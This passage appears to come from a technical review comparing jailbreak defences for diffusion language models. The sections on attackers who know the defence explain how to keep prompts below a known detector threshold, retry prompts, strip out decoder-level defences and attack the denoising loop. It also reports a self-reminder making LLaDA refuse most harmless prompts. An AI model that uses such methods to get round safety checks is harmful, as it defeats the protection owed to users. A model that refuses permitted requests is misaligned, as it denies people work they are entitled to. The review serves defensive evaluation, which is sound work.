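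On LLaDA-1.5, the average attack success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 40.5% to 26.8%, but DIJA's fell only from 74.2% to 71.9%. The small drop for DIJA probably understates the gain. One judge's rate for the undefended model had a standard deviation of 26.2 points across the three runs, so one run was probably unusually low. On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, where the starting rates were steadier, DIJA's success rate fell by 16.4 and 11.5 points. Dream's average on JailbreakBench hardly changed, from 18.5% to 17.3%, and the self-reminder did better, at 15.8%.

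The reminder nearly doubled the success of the role-play prefix on LLaDA, although in the tests by Li and colleagues, a reminder with almost the same wording lowered the success of every prompt-based attack that had worked at all on that model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effect of fixed safety instructions depends strongly on the model, but both studies tested LLaDA, so the type of attack must matter too. Adding a reminder without testing it against role-play prompts could make a system less safe.

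The paper's claims also became weaker between versions. The first version's abstract reported an ASR of 0.64%, while the revised abstract gives no figure. In the revised results, the defence's lowest average ASR on any model and collection is 17.3%, and only the role-play prefix has success rates below 1%. The method and the tests changed, so the two versions' results are not directly comparable. An earlier version steered at a fixed strength in the network's last layer and wrote each answer as one 128-token block. The revised version adjusts the strength at every step and writes in 32-token blocks.

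The earlier version includes an ablation on 50 harmful prompts that LLaDA had answered, so the rate without a defence was 100%. It fell to 18% with the full defence, 54% without the initial steering and 56% without any remasking. When the decoder remasked text but didn't steer while rewriting it, the rate was 66%, so rewriting without steering added no protection beyond the initial steering.

That test has only 50 prompts, so each counts for 2 percentage points. Selecting prompts that had already produced harmful answers also exaggerates the effect, because almost any change to the decoder would make some of those answers harmless. Comparing the variants with one another is more reliable than comparing them with the 100% baseline, and it suggests that steering and rewriting work better together. The DIJA results in the discussion of rewriting showed that masking the prompt also matters in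 the revised system.

### The conflict over Dream

The two papers report opposite results for DiffuGuard on Dream, though their tests differ in almost every respect. Li and colleagues report that it cuts DIJA's success rate from 99.23% to 6.94%. Lee and colleagues report that it raises DIJA's success rate from 35.8% to 56.7%, and the average across their three attacks from 18.5% to 42.2%.

| | Li and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
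|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Average of Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss |
| Steps for 128 tokens | 64 | 128 |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Block size for Dream | None given | 32 tokens |
| DIJA success without a defence | 99.23% | 35.8% |
| DIJA success with DiffuGuard | 6.94% | 56.7% |
| Dream's accuracy on GSM8K without a defence | 77.48% | 33.9% |

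The last row, which measures school mathematics rather than safety, may be the most revealing. Undefended Dream solved fewer than half as many problems in the second study as in the first, so the two teams ran the model very differently. LLaDA's scores were much closer, at 74.68% in one study and 82.5% in the other. Something in Lee and colleagues' setup seems to suit Dream badly.

The starting rate of 35.8% for DIJA is the average of 64.3% when judged by Llama Guard 4 and 7.3% when judged by gpt-oss. With DiffuGuard, the rate fell slightly to 60.0% under Llama Guard 4 but rose sevenfold to 53.3% under gpt-oss. Published rates for this attack on undefended Dream vary even more widely, from under 4% in one test by Wang and colleagues to 100% when Wen and colleagues count refusal phrases.

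Broken text probably explains much of the judges' disagreement. With DiffuGuard, 67.6% to 96.7% of Dream's answers were broken, depending on the attack and the collection. gpt-oss is instructed to check first whether the model refused, so it could count a broken answer, which contains no refusal, as a successful attack. Li and colleagues' judge counts filler as safe, so it could count the same answer as a successful defence.

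However, broken text doesn't explain everything, because both of Lee and colleagues' judges found more harmful answers with DiffuGuard under the two prompt attacks. With the role-play prefix, the rates rose from zero to 28.7% and 42.0%. With PAP, they rose from 8.3% to 24.3% and from 31.3% to 45.0%. The cause may be the ban on the words of Dream's original refusals. Li and colleagues' tests were unlikely to find this problem, because they used neither attack, and AutoDAN and GCG never succeeded on Dream.

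Block size could also matter, because with 32-token blocks DiffuGuard's single repair covers only a quarter of a 128-token answer. This might explain why DiffuGuard cut DIJA's success rate on LLaDA to 51.92% in its own paper but only to 76.5% in the other study. Smaller blocks can't easily explain Dream's broken answers, though. They should make the rewritten text more coherent, because the decoder then commits about 4 tokens per repair step instead of 14.

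The tests by Yusuf and colleagues support parts of both accounts. Their first study came close to the original result, but in their second, the judges disagreed about answers that were very hard to read. DiffuGuard clearly changes what Dream writes in response to DIJA, but whether the new text is rated safe depends on the judge. Human readers would have to check the answers to determine whether they are safe.

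### Where the judges agree

Li and colleagues compared their judge with human readers on WildJailbreak and PAD, but not on DIJA. The readers classified 200 answers from each collection by whether the model tried to refuse. The table gives ASRs in per cent, before and after the defence. The paper labels the defence "DiffuGuard", but the GPT-4o-mini figures match the main results for DiffuGuard with the self-reminder.

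| Model and attack | Llama Guard 3 | Human readers | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, WildJailbreak | 7.75 → 2.45 | 22.50 → 6.00 | 23.95 → 8.50 |
| LLaDA, PAD | 86.54 → 17.12 | 91.50 → 21.50 | 93.65 → 24.42 |
| Dream, WildJailbreak | 0.40 → 0.10 | 2.00 → 0.50 | 3.30 → 1.05 |
| Dream, PAD | 70.38 → 19.42 | 90.00 → 30.50 | 99.23 → 37.31 |

GPT-4o-mini's harm ratings are close to the human readers' on LLaDA and somewhat stricter on Dream. On WildJailbreak, Llama Guard 3 labels only about a third as many answers harmful as the readers do. But all three agree quite well on the proportional improvement. On LLaDA, for example, the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak falls by 68% according to Llama Guard, 73% according to the readers and 65% according to GPT-4o-mini. Relative reductions therefore seem more consistent across judges than the rates themselves, at least when the text stays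 readable.

The human results are also mild evidence against the idea that most of Dream's repaired answers were gibberish in the original tests. The readers looked for an attempt to refuse, so gibberish should have counted as a successful attack, yet they put only 30.50% of the PAD answers in that category. They may, however, have chosen not to count nonsense.

Measured attack success can depend as much on the requests as on the judge. In a further test with HarmBench requests and HarmBench's own classifier, PAD never succeeded against undefended Dream, although it had succeeded 99.23% of the time on AdvBench. Yusuf and colleagues measured a 51.7% success rate with 100 HarmBench requests and the same classifier. Li and colleagues do not explain their 0% result. In the same test on LLaDA, the defence still lowered PAD's success rate from 50.37% to 14.39%.

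### What protection costs

Lee and colleagues measured the drawbacks of all the defences in one setup, so their figures are the best for a direct comparison. The table combines these figures with the JailbreakBench results. ASR is the average over their three attacks, "refusals" is the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused, and the two mathematics columns give accuracy. MATH-500 contains 500 problems harder than those in GSM8K. All figures except the extra work are percentages.

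| Model and defence | ASR | DIJA ASR | Refusals | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 41.4 | 85.5 | 11.5 | 82.5 | 34.7 | None |
| LLaDA, self-reminder | 50.7 | 88.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 35.6 | Longer prompt |
| LLaDA, DiffuGuard | 33.5 | 76.5 | 17.6 | 12.7 | 6.0 | Up to 9 passes |
| LLaDA, Lee and colleagues' defence | 22.7 | 63.4 | 13.8 | 73.0 | 34.5 | 19.5% more compute |
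| Dream, none | 18.5 | 35.8 | 32.9 | 33.9 | 16.2 | None |
| Dream, self-reminder | 15.8 | 35.5 | 51.9 | 33.2 | 17.0 | Longer prompt |
| Dream, DiffuGuard | 42.2 | 56.7 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 | Up to 9 passes |
| Dream, Lee and colleagues' defence | 17.3 | 36.0 | 23.7 | 31.7 | 15.6 | Not measured separately |

The self-reminder adds almost no computation, but with it LLaDA refused 84.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It also refused 58.7% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, compared with 2.5% without the reminder. Yet its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose to 63.7%, which is impossible if it refused more than half of the same questions, so the two tests probably used different formats. Even if the refusal figures are somewhat too high, they matter for DiffuGuard, because its headline figure of 14.7% depends on a reminder with nearly identical wording. Neither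 team measured over-refusal on XSTest for DiffuGuard combined with the reminder.

The studies also differ on DiffuGuard's effect on mathematics. Li and colleagues found that the noise lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score by only 3 points. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU and programming with HumanEval, presenting those results in a chart and describing the overall effect as not significant. Lee and colleagues found that DiffuGuard cut LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy from 82.5% to 12.7%, with a similar drop for LLaDA-1.5.

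Noise alone is unlikely to have caused this collapse, since even three times the usual amount did far less damage in the original study. A more likely cause is that the audit raised false alarms and the repair banned correct digits. A mathematics problem has no attack template to strip away, so the result may depend on how Lee and colleagues split the prompt. Dream's accuracy didn't change, which suggests the same procedure raised no alarms on that model.

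Their own defence lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score by 9.5 points, equivalent to more than one in nine of the problems it had solved. LLaDA-1.5 lost 4.0 points and Dream lost 2.2, while all three models' MATH-500 scores stayed within a point of the originals. GSM8K problems are stories about people, shopping and journeys, and most MATH-500 problems are more abstract. A detector trained on chat prompts may raise more false alarms on stories, and a flagged problem that has lost 80% of its words is rarely solvable. Steering could also disrupt the arithmetic directly, and the published results don't separate these two explanations.

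Li and colleagues call DiffuGuard's delay negligible, and counting the passes mostly supports this. The defence needs one pass over the core request and, if it flags the request, 8 more for the repair. For an answer written in 64 steps, this adds about 14% to the number of passes for a flagged request and less than 2% for any other. This count excludes the work of finding the core request.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, one check after the first block added 19.5% to the total computation and lowered DIJA's success rate on LLaDA, as measured by Llama Guard 4, by almost 19 points. Checking after every block raised the added computation to 39.4% and lowered that rate by a further amount of fewer than 7 points.

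The classifier is tiny, so most of the extra computation must come from steering and rewriting. Rewriting a 32-token block would repeat 32 of the 128 steps, adding 25% more computation to each flagged request. If the team measured computation on attack prompts, an average increase of 19.5% would be consistent with a detector that flagged roughly three quarters of them. A service that receives few attacks would then need much less extra computation on average, though users whose requests are flagged would wait noticeably longer.

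A2D looks much better on these measures for anyone who can retrain the model. In tests by Jeung and colleagues, it stopped DIJA almost completely and added no decoding steps.

### Longer answers and larger models

Both teams' main tests used answers of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. That is long enough for a refusal or the start of a set of instructions, but a practical guide to something dangerous would usually be longer. A judge can therefore see whether the model starts to comply, but not whether it would have produced something useful. The limit may also distort the mathematics scores, because a model can run out of space before it reaches the result.

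Longer answers would also weaken the defences. The first 32 tokens are a quarter of a 128-token answer but only 1.6% of a 2,048-token one. Lee and colleagues' single check would reveal little about the rest, and checking every block would take 64 checks instead of 4. DiffuGuard has the same problem when it runs with short blocks. If it treated the whole 2,048-token answer as a single block, its 8 repair steps would have to commit about 230 tokens each, and the text would probably become incoherent.

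All the models in these comparisons have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models may refuse more reliably, as Dream does on disguised requests, which would leave less for a defence to improve. They may also be better at completing an attacker's template. Either way, the thresholds, layers and steering directions would need refitting.

Faster decoders would also change how much repair slows generation. DiffusionGemma finishes a block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, so 8 repair steps would add two thirds to that block's time. Its decoder can already revise any token in the block, so it might need fewer repair steps, or it might undo the repair by restoring the words that fit the attacker's prompt. Neither team tested such a model, and Lee and colleagues note that their tests also leave out other languages and long contexts.

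## Attackers who know the defence

PAD and DIJA produce the same prompts whether or not a defence is running. A real attacker whose prompt fails can reword it and try again, or read the paper describing the defence and look for inputs it misses. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack. A low ASR on a fixed set of prompts shows that the defence stops most of those prompts, but is little evidence that it would stop the ones an attacker would try next.

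In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published language model defences. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against two defences that add emphasis to the user's instructions, a standard set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a tailored search succeeded over 95% of the time. Four of the 12 defences were separate detectors, and attacks succeeded 71% of the time against the most resistant of these.

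None of the 12 defences was designed for diffusion models, but they use similar ideas to the defences in this report. Like some of the 12, the self-reminder adds instructions, Recovery Alignment trains on examples of attacks, and DiffuGuard's audit is a detector.

### What the attacker can reach

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) classifies attackers by their knowledge, query budget and access to the target. Access matters most for a defence built into the decoder, because it determines whether the defence runs.

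An attacker using a hosted service can usually only send prompts and read answers, but may still know the defence's published design and can learn from each refusal. *MaskForge* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack of this kind that learns from earlier attempts. It succeeded 85% of the time against Dream trained with A2D, which teaches a model to end its answer when the context is harmful.

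In the same test, A2D cut PAD's success rate from 66% to 30% and DIJA's from 79% to 26%. Jeung and colleagues had measured 0% for DIJA on Dream with A2D, so the copy of A2D that Ma and colleagues trained was probably weaker than the original. Ma and colleagues also found that a self-reminder, which DiffuGuard needs for its best results, barely affected their attack on any of four models. They did not test a remasking defence.

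If a service runs an open model such as LLaDA, an attacker can download the same weights, read the hidden states and calculate how each change to a prompt would affect a detector's score. The operator still runs the decoder, but the attacker can test prompts on a private copy and send only those that work. Someone who can also alter the hidden states can steer the model to refuse less often, as *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports for two LLaDA models and MMaDA.

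Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls the decoding loop and can leave out DiffuGuard, SAD and RAEC, because all three are extra code around an unchanged model. The relevant attack success rate (ASR) for this attacker is the one measured without these defences. A2D and Recovery Alignment are harder to remove because they change the weights, although an attacker who has the weights can try to undo them with further training.

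An attacker who controls the loop can also attack the denoising process itself. In *Re-Mask and Redirect*, Singh (2026) reports that one such attack succeeded on 76.1% of 159 HarmBench requests with the original LLaDA and on 89.9% with A2D. The gap is about three times its standard error, so A2D probably made this attack easier. Singh suggests this is because a model trained to stop silently leaves no written refusal in the draft to counteract the attack.

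Singh also tested a check that compares the draft with the model's own earlier predictions. In a small test, it detected all 50 attacks with no false alarms, but it is useful only if the attacker can't remove it. Singh warns that Mercury 2 can show customers its intermediate drafts. However, seeing the drafts doesn't by itself let customers change them, and the experiments covered only open models.

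The standard tests of remasking defences assume an attacker with an unusual mix of powers. The attacker uses DIJA or PAD to place text where the model's own draft would normally go, but leaves the operator's decoder and its defence in place. A service that fills gaps in customers' documents or code might face such an attacker. On a private computer, anyone able to place that text could usually switch off the defence as well.

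### DiffuGuard's adaptive tests

DiffuGuard appears to be the only remasking defence with a published adaptive test. Li and colleagues tested it against three stronger versions of PAD. The first tried each prompt five times at different temperatures and counted as successful if any attempt worked. The second used GCG, the gradient-based search, to find additions to the prompt that lower Safety Divergence, the score that triggers the repair. The third used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite the prompts to lower the same score.

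The table gives ASRs in per cent. Judging by the figures for unchanged PAD, the defended models again had a self-reminder as well as DiffuGuard. The undefended models had no reminder.

| Attack | LLaDA, no defence | LLaDA, defended | Dream, no defence | Dream, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD, unchanged | 93.65 | 24.42 | 99.23 | 37.31 |
| Five attempts per prompt | 98.85 | 35.96 | 100 | 40.38 |
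| Gradient search against the detector | 88.27 | 44.42 | 95.96 | 65.96 |
| Prompts rewritten against the detector | 98.84 | 65.58 | 98.27 | 84.62 |

Li and colleagues conclude that DiffuGuard "maintains robust defensive capabilities". That fairly describes the results for repeated attempts, especially on Dream, where the 3-point rise is no larger than the differences between runs of the same test elsewhere in the paper. It doesn't fit the results for rewritten prompts in the last row. The defence reduced their success by only 34% on LLaDA and 14% on Dream, compared with 74% and 62% for unchanged PAD. An attacker using the rewritten prompts still succeeds with two thirds or more of the requests and has largely beaten the defence, even if an undefended model would do worse.

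On LLaDA, the rewritten prompts probably weakened the reminder as well as evading the detector. Unchanged PAD succeeded 30.58% of the time against the reminder alone. If the rewritten prompts had only avoided the repair, their ASR should have returned to roughly that level, but it was more than twice as high. On Dream, the reminder alone had almost no effect on PAD, which succeeded 98.65% of the time. The rewritten prompts succeeded less often, at 84.62%, which suggests that the audit still caught some of them.

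A more determined attacker could probably do better. Both searches were designed to lower the detector's score, and neither directly rewarded a harmful final answer. This seems to have weakened the gradient attack, whose success rate against undefended LLaDA fell from 93.65% to 88.27%. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable for language models and generally recommend searching over text instead. Li and colleagues give no query budget for the rewriting and didn't run adaptive versions of DIJA.

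### Why one known threshold is a weak point

DiffuGuard starts its repair when Safety Divergence reaches 0.1, so an attacker only has to keep the score below that threshold and doesn't need to make the prompt look completely harmless. At a score of 0.25, which seems typical of DIJA prompts on LLaDA, the two hidden-state vectors are about 41 degrees apart, roughly 15 degrees more than at the threshold. The attacker has to close that gap while keeping the attack effective.

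The score depends only on the prompt, so an attacker with a copy of the model can also calculate it in advance, without generating an answer or sending anything to the operator. An attacker without the weights can still learn from whether the service returns a useful answer, although this is slower and may attract attention.

Lowering the threshold makes the target harder to reach but will probably cause more false alarms. Keeping the threshold secret may help a little. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, relies on a test instruction hidden from the attacker. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. Their attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

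### Random choices and repeated attempts

DiffuGuard makes random choices when it orders the tokens and when it selects which ones to erase. These choices can spoil a particular attempt, but the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $a$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-a)^K.$$

With LLaDA's defended rate of 24.42%, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 75% of the time. The measured figure was only 35.96%, so the attempts were far from independent. The audit is a likely reason, because Safety Divergence has no random component and a prompt that triggers the repair once will trigger it every time. Repeated attempts change the noise and the words that survive the repair, but not the result of the audit.

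Five attempts is a small number, however. If a prompt succeeds 2% of the time, it has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once in five attempts, but an 87% chance in 100. A prompt that looks safe in the published test could therefore be a reliable attack for someone with an ordinary computer who can run it many times.

The same arithmetic applies to a random threshold. If the decoder drew a new threshold between 0.05 and 0.15 for every request, a prompt that scored 0.10 would avoid the repair half the time and have a 97% chance of avoiding it at least once in five attempts. Deriving the threshold from the prompt and a secret key would prevent this, because repeating a prompt would give the same threshold. The attacker could still change a word and try again, so the operator would also need to limit the number of attempts.

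### Defences with no adaptive test

Lee and colleagues did not test any attacks designed around their defence, but one of their ablations gives a rough idea of what such an attack might achieve. Removing the detector raised DIJA's ASR on LLaDA from 63.4% to 84.0%, almost the undefended rate. An attacker who could keep the detector from firing might therefore remove nearly all of the protection against DIJA, even with steering active.

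The paper gives the detector's threshold, so an attacker who also has the model and the classifier could calculate the detector's response to any draft. Testing the defence against an attacker with this information therefore seems essential.

Wang and colleagues gave RAEC a slightly harder test by including PAIR, which revises its prompts based on the model's answers. But PAIR is a general attack, and they ran it without information about the refusal words or the threshold that RAEC uses. The paper's listed limitations cover other model designs and harmful fine-tuning, but not attackers who adapt their prompts.

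There also appears to be no published adaptive test of SAD or SADDER. In later tests by Yusuf and colleagues, neither method made much difference against DIJA on LLaDA, so an adaptive attack would have little protection to remove in that setting.

Attack research on these models is at an early stage. Alotaibi and Ahmed list only four papers that target a diffusion language model, though this is a side topic in their survey. Li and colleagues note that many adaptive methods for autoregressive models are difficult to transfer, so they designed their own simple versions. The lack of stronger published attacks is therefore only weak evidence that the defences would withstand such attacks.

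### What a fair test would need

A fair test should state what access the attacker has and keep it the same for every defence. One version should let the attacker only send prompts and read answers, and another should also provide the weights, the detector and all its settings. Testing an attacker who controls the decoding loop makes sense only for defences built into the weights.

The attacks should aim at the answer the user finally receives. Let $f$ be the probability that the detector flags an attack, $h_0$ the probability of a harmful answer if it doesn't, and $h_1$ the probability of a harmful answer after the repair. The attack then succeeds with probability

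$$P=(1-f)\,h_0+f\,h_1.$$

If $f=0.9$, $h_0=0.95$ and $h_1=0.2$, the ASR is about 28%. An attack that lowers $f$ to 0.4 raises the ASR to 65%. An attack that evades the detector no more often but raises $h_1$ to 0.6 does almost as well, at 64%. Li and colleagues' two searches rewarded only a lower $f$. A full test would let the attacker search for prompts that evade the detector, prompts whose repaired answers remain harmful, and prompts that do some of both.

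The comparison should include a decoder that returns a standard refusal after every alarm, for which $h_1$ is zero. The test should also measure false alarms and answer quality at the same settings the attacker faces, to show whether a repair is worth its extra risk.

Every attack evaluation should also state its query budget, and preferably report results after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. Results after few attempts are informative for a hosted service that can suspend suspicious accounts. An attacker with a private copy of the model can keep trying without being suspended. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

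Judges need similar care, because an attack that searches for a high score from one judge may find harmless text that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. The final scores should come from several judges that the attack did not use, with unreadable answers in a separate category. People should also read the apparent successes, as Nasr and colleagues did for all of theirs. DiffuGuard's results with additional judges and human readers cover only the fixed attacks.

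Tests should also include human attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of the defence and asking its designers to spend time trying to break it. Much of this testing could begin now for remasking defences, since the papers on DiffuGuard, RAEC, SAD and Lee and colleagues' method all link to their code.

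A better attack could later break a defence that survived all of these. Defences that failed might still be worth running on a hosted service, because they can stop attackers who make little effort, as Nasr and colleagues say of detectors.
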